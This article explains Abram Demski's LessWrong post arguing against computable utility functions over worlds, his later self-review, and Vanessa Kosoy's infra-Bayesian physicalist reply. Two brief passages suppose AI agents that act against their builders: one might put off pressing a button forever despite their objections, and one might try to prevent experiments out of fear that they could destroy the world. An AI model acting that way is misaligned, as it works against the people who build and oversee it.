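# Abram Demski's self-review of "An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions"

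## The 2020 post and the argument it made

In April 2020, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski published *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. He argued that a rational agent can have coherent preferences without any rule that scores complete descriptions of the world. Demski and several other researchers reassessed the argument in the 2020 Review, LessWrong's retrospective on that year's posts, which ran from December 2021 to early 2022.

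The background to the post is expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the act makes each outcome. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely. She values being dry but burdened with an umbrella at 5, getting wet at 0, and being dry with her hands free at 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since she will be dry but burdened whether or not it rains. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

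Theorists usually derive such numbers from preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) started from a ranking of lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities over a set of outcomes. They proved that if the ranking meets four conditions, some utility function on the outcomes reproduces it. Leonard Savage (1954) started from an agent's ranking of acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. He derived a probability for each state, as well as a utility for each outcome, from that ranking.

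Both theories assign utility to outcomes first, then derive the value of gambles and acts from it. Neither theory specifies how detailed an outcome has to be, but Savage's axioms favour very detailed ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains. If lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, "I drink lemonade" is not specific enough to be an outcome. It has to become "I drink lemonade in hot weather", then perhaps "I drink lemonade in hot weather with a friend who likes lemonade". Continuing to add detail in this way eventually produces a world, which is a complete description of how things could be.

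### Reductive utility

Demski argues against a view he calls "reductive utility", which has three tenets. First, worlds are possible physical configurations of the universe, and an agent's beliefs are about which one is real. Second, the agent's preferences come from a utility function that gives every world a real number. Third, that function is computable, meaning that a single program can approximate the utility of any world to within any given margin of error and always halt.

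Demski recognized that he might be attacking a view nobody holds. He could not recall anyone stating and defending it outside conversation, though he expected that many people assume much of it. So he gave reasons for each tenet before attacking it.

The first rests on ordinary physical reductionism. On this view, the world is made of some basic stuff, perhaps quarks or strings, and a list of logically independent, elementary statements about that stuff determines everything else. If that is all there is to know, it seems natural for an agent's beliefs to be about which combination of these statements is true. Demski calls this standpoint the "view from nowhere", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. He still counts the view as reductive if the agent is also uncertain about where in the universe it is located.

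The second tenet has the advantage that a function of worlds lets an agent care about things it will never observe. Standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a reward signal it receives, does not allow for this. The tenet also rules out moral facts that are independent of the other facts about a world, since anyone who knew everything about a world would know how good it was. The drawback is that if worlds consist of quarks and the agent cares about beauty and consciousness, the utility function has to compute both from the quarks.

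Computability looks like the easiest of the three tenets to grant. An agent has to use its utility function somehow, and a function that no program can evaluate is no help if it has to work as part of a brain, or if the agent chooses by trying out options and scoring them. It is also hard to name a preference people have that no program could evaluate, or to say what it would mean for a computable agent to have one. Demski says he is glad if readers find this argument unconvincing. Computability is the tenet that matters most for his attack, because it excludes more than it seems to.

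### What a computable utility function cannot express

A world can be written as an infinite string of ones and zeros, each recording whether one elementary statement is true. A program that evaluates worlds must stop, so it can read only finitely many digits. If it reads the first million digits of a world and answers 7, with a margin of error of 0.1, it will give the same answer for every other world that begins with those digits. All of those worlds must therefore have utilities between 6.9 and 7.1. The same holds for any margin, however small, so worlds that agree on enough of their first digits must be close in utility. This is what it means for the utility function to be continuous.

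Demski's counterexample comes from a puzzle called the procrastination paradox. An agent has a button that it can press on any day. Pressing it is worth +10 regardless of the day, and never pressing it is worth −10. Each world is a string such as 000000100…, where the 1 marks the day of the press. The obvious program for computing utility searches the string for a 1 and outputs 10 when it finds one, but it runs forever on the string of endless zeros.

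No program, however clever, can compute this utility function. A correct program asked for the utility of the all-zero world to within 1 must eventually stop and output a number near −10. By then it has read only finitely many zeros, perhaps a billion. It would give the same output for a world with a billion zeros followed by a 1, but that world is worth +10. If the 1 had to appear by a deadline, a program could read that far and stop. Including the agent's own source code in the description of the world does not help in general, because a program cannot always tell from a piece of code whether the code will ever do a given thing.

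So reductive utility rules out this preference. Demski admits that a defender of reductive utility may see this as a success, because the same rule excludes other troublesome cases, such as the St. Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble has infinite expected value. The example is evidence against reductive utility only for someone who thinks it is legitimate to want something done eventually, with no deadline.

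### The Jeffrey-Bolker framework

Demski's alternative is the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, and Demski later wrote that the post mostly passes on Jeffrey's insights. The mathematician Ethan Bolker gave the theory its axioms. *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker 1967) states one theorem on when probabilities and utilities can represent a preference ranking, and another on how far the ranking determines them. The post sketches the framework without the axioms, which *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome 1990) gives compactly.

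The starting point is a collection of events. An event, or proposition, is anything the agent can think of as true or false, such as "it rains" or "I press the button". The collection is a Boolean algebra, which means that whenever it contains A and B, it also contains "A and B", "A or B" and "not A". Bolker's theorem also requires the algebra to be complete, so that it contains the "or" of infinitely many events, such as "I press on day 1, or on day 2, or on day 3, and so on". Finally, the algebra must be atomless, meaning that every event except the impossible one contains a strictly narrower event that is still possible. For example, an event can always be narrowed by adding how some coin would land.

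The agent ranks every event except the impossible one. The ranking must cover every pair of events and be transitive, meaning that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Three more conditions are specific to the theory.

- **Averaging.** Suppose A and B cannot both be true. If A ranks above B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them, and if they tie, "A or B" ties with both.
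- **Impartiality.** Suppose A and B cannot both be true and they tie. Take a third event C that is incompatible with each and does not tie with them. If "A or C" ties with "B or C", then "A or D" must tie with "B or D" for every event D that is incompatible with A and B.
- **Continuity.** If a sequence of ever narrower events, or ever wider ones, closes in on some possible event, the places of its members in the ranking must close in on the place of that event.

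Averaging is easy to accept. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a later LessWrong post comparing Savage's framework with Jeffrey's, gives the example of a choice between two museums. Someone who would rather visit the first should rank "one or the other" below a sure visit to the first and above a sure visit to the second.

The impartiality axiom relies on a test for equal probability. If A and B are equally good and C is better, then "A or C" is better than "B or C" exactly when A is less probable than B, because C then makes up more of the mixture. A tie shows that A and B are equally probable, and the axiom requires the test to give the same result whichever third event the agent uses. Jeffrey admitted, "The axiom is there because we need it". Broome objects that this explanation of the test already assumes the weighting by probability that the axioms are supposed to establish,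 but he finds the same fault in Savage's corresponding postulate. In his symposium notes, *The Logic of Decision* (1998), Bolker compares impartiality to Euclid's parallel postulate. Rankings that satisfy averaging but not impartiality have a looser numerical representation, in which probability and value cannot be separated.

Given all this, Bolker's theorem delivers two measures on the events. One is a probability P, which is above zero for every event in the ranking. The other, which may be negative, is written ν. The desirability of an event is the quotient U(E) = ν(E)/P(E), and the agent ranks one event above another exactly when its desirability is higher. Both measures add up over incompatible events. Any other event A splits E into two parts, E₁, in which A is true, and E₂, in which A is false. So long as both parts are possible, the averaging rule follows:

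U(E) = [P(E₁) × U(E₁) + P(E₂) × U(E₂)] / [P(E₁) + P(E₂)]

Broome takes the event "I have a refreshing swim with friends" and splits it by whether the swimmer gets cramp. If a swim with cramp has probability 0.01 and desirability −20, and a swim without cramp has probability 0.19 and desirability 10, then the swim as a whole has desirability (−0.2 + 1.9)/0.2 = 8.5. This is the expected utility given that the swim takes place. A swim with cramp can itself be split by whether the swimmer drowns, and those parts can be split further. Since the algebra has no atoms, the splitting never ends, and no event has a value that is independent of the agent's beliefs.

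### How far the ranking fixes the numbers

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory the ranking fixes utility up to a choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales. Savage's ranking fixes the probabilities completely as well. Bolker's theorem gives less. From any pair P and ν that represents a ranking, one can form another pair, P′ = cν + dP and ν′ = aν + bP, that represents the same ranking. The constants must satisfy ad − bc > 0, and P′ must be positive for every possible event and equal to 1 for the certain one. Desirability then changes to

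U′ = (aU + b)/(cU + d),

which mathematicians call a fractional linear transformation.

Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to press the button at some point or never press it, and assigns these outcomes desirabilities of +10 and −10. Setting a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.05 and d = 1 gives pressing a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of about 6.7, and never pressing a probability of 0.25 and a desirability of −20. The agent still ranks all events in the same order. We therefore can't tell from its preferences whether it is undecided about the button, or fairly confident of pressing it and more horrified by the alternative.

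The exception is when desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit. Then c must be zero, the probabilities are unique, and desirability is fixed up to zero point and unit. Otherwise uniqueness takes extra assumptions, for example about which events the agent finds more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this lack of uniqueness may be one of the main reasons economists, who have traditionally wanted to infer beliefs from preferences, have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. The philosopher James Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory gets this right, because reasonable conditions on preference should not be expected to determine a person's beliefs uniquely.

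The looseness comes from requiring fewer preferences of the agent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent must rank every gamble over the outcomes, with any probabilities attached. Savage's must rank every assignment of outcomes to states, even those she thinks absurd. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it does not. Jeffrey's agent ranks only events that she considers possible, and each event keeps the probability she actually gives it. In a comment on his earlier post *Probability Is Real and Value Is Complex*, Demski concludes that a utility function is "a gadget for turning probability distributions into expected values". A theory that doesn't require the agent to rank arbitrary probability distributions therefore doesn't need a utility function.

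Jeffrey's framework also puts acts into the same algebra as everything else. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) uses it to model agents who gradually clarify what they want, because every finer description of an option is already an event in the algebra. Critics object that the theory confuses evidence with causes. In Broome's version of the complaint, you face a prisoners' dilemma against a twin who thinks as you do. Acting nicely has the higher desirability, since it is a sign that your twin will act nicely too, yet you would do better by acting nastily whatever your twin does. Broome treats the framework as a theory of how good things are and leaves what to do as a separate question. Demski mainly needs a theory of how good things are, and in the button example the two questions cannot have different answers, because pressing the button secures the +10.

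### Preferences without worlds

Demski uses this framework to deny all three tenets. In it, a world would be an event so specific that no further detail could be added. Ranking events does not require such events to exist, and Bolker's axioms rule them out because the algebra is atomless, though Demski doubts that Jeffrey himself was committed to ruling them out. Beliefs are about whatever the agent can think about. Tables and chairs have the same status as quarks, since the agent infers all of them from experience. Physics may still be true, but the agent does not have to start from it.

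If there are no worlds, a utility function has nothing to be defined on. The reductive view defines utility on worlds first, then obtains the expected utility of an event by averaging over the worlds in it. In Demski's view, the agent evaluates events directly, and the averaging rule requires those evaluations to be consistent with each other. He finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

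This breaks with tradition less than the phrase "Against Utility Functions" suggests, which is why the title also says "Orthodox." An ordinary utility function still yields a ranking of the right kind. Bolker's standard example takes the probability-weighted sum of such a function over an event and divides it by the event's probability. Broome also accepts describing events as sets of possible worlds, as long as no single world counts as an event. Demski drops the requirement to start from a function on worlds, which also removes the reason for insisting that such a function be computable.

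Computation does not appear in the axioms. Demski suggests that if expectations are basic, it becomes natural to require that the agent be able to evaluate events and revise those evaluations as evidence comes in, and unnatural to require that it be able to evaluate a whole world. He concedes that one could impose the same requirement within standard probability theory, so this step does not strictly require the framework.

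His illustration uses the button again. Suppose the agent starts with probability 2^−(t+1) of first pressing it on day t, for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. These probabilities (1/4, 1/8, 1/16, ...) add up to 1/2, and the other 1/2 is the probability of never pressing. After n days without a press, the initial probabilities of the remaining days total 2^−(n+1), compared with 1/2 for never pressing, so the chance of ever pressing is now 1/(1 + 2^n). The averaging rule then gives the desirability of the agent's situation.

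| Days without a press | Chance of ever pressing | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | −9.98 |

The rows are consistent with each other, as the rule requires. At the start, the agent has a 1/4 chance of pressing on the first day, worth 10, and a 3/4 chance of reaching the second row, worth −3.3, so the probability-weighted average is 0. The agent can calculate each entry with a line of arithmetic, without finding out whether it will ever press, even though no program can compute the underlying function on worlds.

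The example also separates two kinds of continuity. The preference is discontinuous as a function of worlds, because a world with a billion zeros before its 1 is worth 20 more than the world of endless zeros. It is continuous as a ranking of events, because as n grows, "no press in the first n days" narrows towards "no press ever" and its desirability falls towards −10. Bolker's axiom requires only the second kind, which holds here because the agent gives never pressing a positive probability. If that probability were zero, "no press ever" would drop out of the ranking, and every remaining event would be worth 10.

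Pressing now is worth 10 in every row, so the agent presses at once, as Demski points out. That makes its initial beliefs rather strange, since they include an even chance that it never presses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi object to any such beliefs, because they hold that a person deciding freely whether to act should not assign a probability to the act.

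Demski offers this example only to show that an agent can revise such preferences coherently, not to solve the procrastination paradox. The paradox concerns what an agent can soundly conclude about its own future conduct. An agent that is certain it will press the button tomorrow loses nothing by waiting today, and if it is equally certain every day, it waits forever. The example avoids this problem by giving the agent doubts from the start. Demski adds that the calculations could become extremely hard with a more complicated prior, so he would rather build on logical induction, a method of assigning beliefs to logical statements that no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit.

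## What Demski said in the Review, and what he gave up

LessWrong's users review each year's posts after a delay, so they can judge which ideas have held up. The 2020 Review had three phases: a preliminary vote, a discussion period that ran until 11 January 2022, and a final vote. A post needed at least one written review to reach the final vote. According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, users nominated 400 posts and reviewed 121 of them. In the final vote, 211 people cast 2,877 votes on which posts had made a significant intellectual contribution.

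*2020 Review*, the announcement that opened the discussion, also invited authors to review their own posts. It suggested three questions: what the author had hoped the post would accomplish, what had been hard or easy about writing it, and what they would have done differently. The organizers offered prizes for helpful reviews and eventually awarded $3,600.

Demski's post received two reviews. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thought he had made a weak case for the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, and won $100 for her review. Ben Pace, who works for the organization that runs LessWrong, praised the post. Demski answered Pace in a comment of about 330 words. This comment is his self-review, since he wrote no separate review and *Reviews 2020*, the list on the related Alignment Forum, contains only Kosoy's and Pace's.

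### Pace's review

Pace's review comes from *Ben Pace's Controversial Picks for the 2020 Review*, which he posted on 27 December 2021 to defend 15 posts he thought other voters had underrated. Demski's was the only post he had given +9, the top score, in the preliminary vote. Pace found it shocking and felt dread as he read it, because Demski was attacking the view that one starts from the universe and treats beliefs as being about it. Pace held that view and relied on it when he discussed Bayesian reasoning.

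Pace came to think that one has to start from the agent instead. He points out that he could have woken up in the world of Harry Potter. He would have been wrong about how the universe works, but he thinks he could still have acted in it and would still have understood that 1 + 1 = 2. So his reasoning must start somewhere that doesn't assume a simple and orderly universe. He calls the post a key step towards a philosophy of embedded agents, meaning agents that are part of the world they reason about.

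Pace discusses beliefs but says almost nothing about preferences, and he doesn't mention the button. He admits that he didn't follow the whole argument and couldn't recall why it mattered that the reductive view makes utility computable. He also describes the alternative more narrowly than Demski does. Pace says his beliefs are now about his "experiences and thoughts", whereas Demski also allows beliefs about tables and quarks. The review does help with Demski's worry that he was attacking a view nobody holds, because Pace had held something like the first tenet, that beliefs are about which physical world is real. But Pace gives no sign of having held the third, that utility must be computable.

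### Demski's reply

Demski answered the question about computability partly by saying that he had made the reductive view "a bit more extreme than it absolutely had to be". He also thought the assumption came naturally to people on LessWrong around 2014, who might well have said that they didn't know what it would mean for humans to have uncomputable utility functions unless the brain itself was uncomputable. Another alignment researcher said something similar around 2019, and that remark directly inspired the post.

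He then said that without computability, the reductive view is just the claim that a utility function really is a function from states of the world to numbers. Such a function does not have to be computable, but people who treat it as a basic part of what an agent is will tend to assume that it is, just as they assume that an agent's beliefs or the laws of physics are computable.

At this point in the reply Demski seems to hit on a better explanation. He had put computability into the reductive view, he says, because he "secretly wanted to make 3 different points":

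1. Beliefs can attach directly to events, without any need for worlds. This seems more general and more flexible, and closer to how people actually reason.
2. Utility can attach directly to events as well, with similar advantages.
3. An uncomputable utility function seems strange if utility is a function of worlds. If utility is a coherent set of expectations about events, it is more natural to suppose that the function on worlds behind those expectations is not computable.

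Demski said he had "set up a false dichotomy for illustration" instead of making these points separately. The post has the reader either accept physical worlds, a utility function and computability together or reject all three. But one can accept some and reject others. One commenter under the post wanted to keep the utility function and apply it to the agent's own models of the world, without having to evaluate quarks. One could also keep physical worlds and let the utility function be uncomputable. Or one could keep physical worlds and require only that the agent can compute its expectations, an option Demski had mentioned in the post.

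Once defenders of utility functions may give up computability, the button example no longer counts against them. The preference is still a function on worlds, and that no program can compute it matters only to someone who requires computability. The remaining objection to utility functions on worlds is that events are more flexible and closer to real reasoning, and the reply contains no new argument for this claim.

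Demski withdraws none of the three points, though he words each cautiously. The points do not imply that an agent with a utility function is irrational, or that people lack one. In the third, he refers to an underlying function on worlds that would justify the agent's expectations, although he stressed in the post that there need not be any worlds. An agent could fit all three descriptions and still have a utility function that it cannot compute.

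Demski closes by saying that the post, like his later *Radical Probabilism*, mostly communicates insights that Jeffrey seems to have had decades earlier. That is fair for the first two points but less so for the third, since the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms don't deal with computation. The post's own contribution, if it has one, is probably using the button to show that an agent can have manageable expectations even when no program can evaluate its worlds.

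### What he had already conceded in 2020

Demski had made some of these admissions long before the Review, in the comments under *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. In 2020, a reader accepted that Jeffrey's framework was reasonable but denied that there was any "case against" utility functions. Demski agreed that his post "didn't do a very good job of delivering a case against utility functions". He wrote that he had shown only that there is a plausibly more useful alternative to one specific view that includes utility functions as one element among several. He concedes more here than in his reply to Pace, because he gives up the claim in his title.

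He did not concede that the two approaches are equally general. Anyone who has probabilities over worlds and a utility function can convert them into Jeffrey's terms by treating sets of worlds as events and expected utility as desirability. Bolker's axioms also require that every event can be split further, but Demski cites a generalization by Zoltan Domotor that relaxes this requirement. Demski had heard that a conversion in the other direction exists but relies on ultrafilters, which mathematicians can often prove exist without being able to construct them. He had been unable to find the conversion or anyone who could explain it.

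From this he drew a stronger version of what became his third point. He argued that computable probabilities and a computable utility function give computable desirabilities, but that computable desirabilities need not come from a computable utility function. If so, Jeffrey's framework would cover more of the minds that a computer could run, even though the two frameworks might describe the same range of possible minds. Demski acknowledged that he had not shown this in detail. In the reply to Pace he makes only the weaker claim that it is natural to suppose the function on worlds is uncomputable.

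Another reader objected that people constantly pursue goals they cannot evaluate. A general who wants to win a war cannot calculate the probability of victory from everything he knows, but he can tell that some actions make victory more likely. An agent could use an uncomputable utility function in the same way, by guessing which of two options scores higher. If so, Demski's main argument for requiring computability was never a good one.

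Demski replied that the post had "a didactic problem" because the reductive view did "not sound that tempting" once he had written it out in full. He still thought it was an easy trap to fall into, because a computable utility function sounds very reasonable until one thinks about it. He also suggested how someone might defend the view. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, estimates how promising a position is without playing out every continuation, but it learned to do so from feedback, which requires something that can score the result. Someone who thinks of agents this way might still conclude that utility has to be computable at some stage.

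Readers disagreed about how tempting the view was. One had found it very tempting until the second half of the post, because discontinuous utility functions had always seemed irrational to them. Another accepted that Demski was not attacking a straw man, but found the demand for computability "completely absurd". Some people evidently did hold the view, which Demski could not show when he published the post, but there are too few comments to judge how common it was.

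Demski once put a lot of weight on the button, as the comments also show. One reader thought that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory was closer to how people judge an action, since people consider what might happen, how likely it is and how good it would be. Demski answered that his "main argument" was the procrastination paradox, which is unnatural in Savage's framework because it suggests an uncomputable utility function. He thought this plausibly outweighed the reader's concern. He did not mention the button in his reply to Pace.

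### The reply against the Review's three questions

The organizers had asked authors what they hoped to accomplish. Demski gave three points he had wanted to make, but didn't explain what he hoped they would achieve. He had explained that better in 2020, when he told a critic that he wanted to capture the widest possible range of rational preferences so that he wouldn't rule out any that humans have. He had an intuition that this would eventually help researchers prove guarantees about systems that learn, but admitted that he had done nothing to validate it. He doesn't say in his reply to the organizers whether that had changed.

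Demski doesn't say in his reply what was hard about writing the post. The closest he comes is the remark about a didactic problem. He implies that he could have made the three points one at a time, but doesn't say that he should have.

Demski never says outright whether he stands by the post. Other authors in *Reviews 2020* are more direct. One says they still stand by their post and restates its two claims, another goes through the terms they have since replaced in a post on neuroscience, and a third describes an error and the paragraph they added to correct it. It would be unfair to expect the same of Demski, since he was replying to one reader's puzzlement.

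The most surprising omission is logical induction. In the post, Demski called it the real basis of his position and the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms a simpler introduction. He also described an unsolved problem with it. If delay brings some benefit, an agent that reasons by logical induction might put off pressing a button forever, while coherently believing that it will press it one day. The people who built the agent might object strongly, and Demski hoped to work out how they could give it feedback that would prevent the mistake. In his reply, he does not report on this work or address Kosoy's objections.

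### After the Review

The post ended up among the winners of LessWrong's annual reviews. The site's developers list it under AI in *reviewWinnerCategories.ts*, a file in the site's code that sorts the winners by subject.

Demski also kept citing the post. He had already linked to it in *Radical Probabilism* in August 2020, four months after publishing it. Pace described that essay as an extension of the same philosophy of embedded agents, and gave it +4. Demski linked to the post again in *Meaning & Agency* in December 2023, nearly two years after the Review ended. He evidently still thought it worth reading, whatever he had come to think of its framing. But it is unclear from the links which of the three points he was relying on, or whether he would still use the button to argue for them. Comments elsewhere on LessWrong also continued to link to the post until at least November 2025.

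## The dispute over what preferences are about

Kosoy agreed "completely" that Demski had identified a real problem about ontology, meaning the set of things and properties an agent uses to describe the world. She thought the case for the Jeffrey-Bolker framework was weak, partly because the framework doesn't solve this problem and an agent can solve it without giving up its utility function.

She considers the view that utility is a function of possible universes, described in the terms of the best available physics. On this view, an agent that wants paperclips and believes in atoms needs a utility function over arrangements of atoms. If it later learns that the world consists of quantum fields, that function no longer applies to anything it believes in. Alignment researchers call this an ontological crisis. She thinks it would be more natural for the agent to have preferences about paperclips,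 or about human welfare, from the start.

Demski complained that a utility function defined on quarks would have to contain its own detectors for beauty and consciousness. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* doesn't discuss an agent whose theory of physics changes. A solution to Kosoy's version of the problem also has to cover what happens when the agent acquires new concepts.

### What the framework leaves out

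Kosoy wrote that a complete solution would explain what language the agent uses to describe events and how it updates their desirabilities after an observation. It would also need proofs that the resulting theory has good properties, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to follow it.

Her complaint about updating is only partly right. If the agent observes an event E that is already in its algebra, it can replace the desirability of each event A with the desirability of "A and E". The agent with the button does this when it lowers its expectations each day. The difficulty comes with new concepts. Suppose "there is a forest here" has a desirability of 4, and the agent then learns to tell apart two equally likely kinds of forest. The averaging rule permits a value of 4 for both kinds, but also 10 for one and −2 for the other. The axioms give no reason to choose either assignment, and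 they describe a fixed algebra that didn't contain the two kinds.

Demski hoped to fill this gap with logical induction, which derives an agent's beliefs from the prices in a simulated betting market. A reader asked in 2020 how such a market could settle on a utility, since the traders have no correct answer to discover. Demski suggested having them trade shares in utility. If the agent receives rewards, the shares pay them out in instalments. If it never receives any, the shares still settle at some price, as collectors' items do, and trading makes the prices increasingly consistent with each other. When the agent must decide whether to pull a lever, for example, the traders bet on how much utility will follow from each choice.

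Only the bets on the choice the agent actually makes can pay out. Demski thought the agent might still learn enough from these, under assumptions he hoped to set out later. The proposal is a sketch of an update rule with no theorem to support it, so Kosoy's judgement that "the burden of proof is not met" seems a fair assessment of the post and its comments.

### Utility in the agent's own terms

Kosoy had already proposed an alternative in the comments in 2020, arguing that the agent's utility function should apply to the universe as described in whatever ontology the agent's values belong to. She calls this ontology "macroscopic". The agent learns physics later, as a more detailed model of how macroscopic things behave. For example, someone who cares about people has a model of a person with many adjustable parameters. Anything that fits the model is a person, whether it turns out to be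 made of atoms or of fields.

Demski worried that such an agent would have Knightian uncertainty about small-scale physics, meaning it would have no definite probabilities for the possibilities. Kosoy's agents assume the worst when they lack probabilities, so an agent with an everyday understanding of physics might fear that any unusual experiment could destroy the world, and try to prevent experiments. Kosoy replied that the agent's uncertainty isn't completely Knightian, because it gives probabilities to more detailed theories that agree with its macroscopic picture. Demski accepted this answer. Another reader added that people didn't worry about the effects of moving one electron before they had heard of electrons, and that those who had heard of them understood them well enough not to worry.

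Demski and Kosoy were closer at this point than the later review suggests. Demski said that one could see Kosoy's position as an example of "don't make utility a function of the microscopic", and he too objected to defining utility that way. They still disagreed about whether to replace the utility function over quarks with another utility function.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

By the time of the Review, Kosoy could cite a formal theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she and Alexander Appel had published in late 2021. She explained it a few months later in an interview with Daniel Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

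An infra-Bayesian agent replaces its single probability distribution with a set of them. It chooses the option whose lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set is highest. Kosoy and Filan discuss an agent that sees one bit a day and has a correct theory of the bits on even days, but no theory of those on odd days. An ordinary Bayesian might treat the odd bits as fair coin flips. If only a third of them are ones, this mistake can stop the agent from learning the pattern on even days. An infra-Bayesian agent can avoid the mistake by including distributions for every possible frequency of ones among the odd bits.

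In the physicalist part of the theory, each of the agent's hypotheses covers both the physical universe and the outputs of programs, and may describe physics in its own terms, such as particles or strings. Utility depends only on which programs the universe runs and what they output. The programs are the same whatever the physics, so the agent's utility function still applies even if the agent completely changes its theory of physics.

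For this to work, the agent must be able to tell which programs a universe is running. Kosoy's test is to suppose that a program outputs 0, then that it outputs 1, and compare what the hypothesis predicts about the physical world in each case. If the predictions are identical, the agent has no reason to think the program is running, but if they have nothing in common, the program is certainly running.

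In an intermediate case, a lamp will be lit with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 1 and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. The predictions overlap by 0.2 for a lit lamp and 0.1 for an unlit one, a total of 0.3, so the probability that the program is running is at least 0.7. The agent locates itself in the universe by applying the same test to its own source code. If the physical world would differ depending on which hand the agent decides to raise on seeing a red room, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

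A paperclip maximizer of this kind needs a model of physics in which it can define paperclips. It wants the universe to run computations that simulate this physics with many paperclips. Kosoy rejects the more obvious approach of caring about physical paperclips directly, because each hypothesis would then need a rule for translating quarks into paperclips.

She wants to avoid translation rules because they cause trouble elsewhere. An agent that describes the world through its camera needs a rule for translating physics into pixels. If someone throws a towel over the camera, the agent may take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black. That idea adds very little complexity to a theory about pixels, even though it would be an extremely contrived law of physics.

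A drawback of Kosoy's solution is that a simulated paperclip is worth as much as a steel one. Filan asked about two universes, one that runs on quantum mechanics and simulates a classical world, and one that runs on classical mechanics and simulates a quantum world. Kosoy agreed that the agent's values can't really distinguish between them. By contrast, an agent in Jeffrey's framework can rank "there is a real forest" above "a computer is simulating a forest". Kosoy's theory shows that a utility function can still apply after a change of physics, but only for agents that accept her view that nothing matters except computations.

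### The monotonicity principle

Kosoy acknowledged in her review that the theory has caveats, chiefly the monotonicity principle. This requires that utility never falls when the universe runs more programs, if program outputs stay the same. For example, a selfish agent whose only possible experiences are being in a red room and being in a green room may prefer either colour. But it must consider having both experiences at least as good as having one, and having one at least as good as having neither.

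So the agent can never wish that a program weren't running, even if the program is a person who wishes they didn't exist. No outcome can be worse than the destruction of the universe, and adding a separate world full of misery can never make things worse.

The principle follows because, however detailed the agent's description of the universe is, a finer one might reveal more programs. In Kosoy's example, quantum fields might consist of something smaller that encodes many suffering people. The agent can therefore be certain that a program is running but can never rule one out. Since it judges its options by the worst case, an agent that disliked some program would always have to assume that the program was running. It could do nothing about this, so the dislike would never affect its choices.

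Kosoy told Filan that the principle was "the weirdest and most controversial, unclear thing about the whole framework". She and Appel considered several interpretations. Humans might not be perfect physicalists, or an agent might never be able to rule out an afterlife and so need not treat death as the worst outcome. They also considered accepting the strange consequences, and the possibility that the theory was wrong. About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy still knew of no solution that didn't require biting "a strange philosophical bullet".

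This weakens Kosoy's reply to Demski, who wanted to avoid ruling out preferences that humans have. Her theory excluded the wish that someone not suffer, which nearly everyone has, while reductive utility excludes the fairly exotic wish to press a button eventually. At the time of the Review, she could show that some utility functions survive a change of ontology, but not that one resembling human values does.

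A later version of the theory drops the principle. Marcus Ogren sets out the new definitions in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. Roughly, the agent now assumes that a program isn't running unless the agent's hypothesis contains a reason why the program must be. The agent can then be confident that a program isn't running, and can prefer that it isn't.

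Kosoy and Appel had mentioned a fix like this in 2021, but expected it to conflict with refinement and to harm the agent's ability to learn. Ogren gives an example of the conflict, using one program with two possible outputs and a physical universe with only one possible state. Under the new definitions, an agent with no opinion about either is sure that the program isn't running. If the agent narrows its beliefs to "the output is 1", it becomes sure that the program is running. Narrowing a belief should only eliminate possibilities, but here it adds one.

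Kosoy thinks the principle still reflects a limit on learning, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't. According to Ogren, the biggest remaining gap in the theory is that nobody has connected it to learning theory. That would include proving bounds on how much an agent loses by not knowing at the start which universe it is in. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that the original article didn't prove such bounds either.

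She had asked Demski for much the same kind of proofs. Her theory is more complete than his because it does more to specify what preferences are about and how an agent should use evidence. But she judged his theory inadequate by a standard that hers doesn't yet meet either.

### Economists and hippies

In 2020, Demski also doubted that humans attach their values to any one macroscopic ontology, an objection to Kosoy's approach that infra-Bayesian physicalism doesn't remove. Kosoy thought it was clear enough that she cared about people, even if nobody could write out the definition. Demski then asked about someone who values beautiful things even when nobody observes them, since it is unclear what objects this value applies to. Kosoy said she could understand valuing wild nature, or wanting a certain computation to produce results with some mathematical property called "beauty". She couldn't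 make sense of anything more abstract, and asked for an example as simple as an agent that maximizes diamonds.

Demski gave a more complex example, in which someone tries to reconcile the values of classical economics with those of a hippie outlook, though the two are largely about different entities. Kosoy had pointed out that an agent can always combine several hypotheses into one by giving each a weight. Demski replied that a weighted mixture suits someone who thinks one outlook is right but isn't sure which, whereas this person thinks both have got something right. Working out how to combine them takes philosophy, and Demski saw no reason to assume that the process ever ends in a function of some fixed set of entities. He compared it to logical induction, in which beliefs keep improving without ever arriving at a finished probability function.

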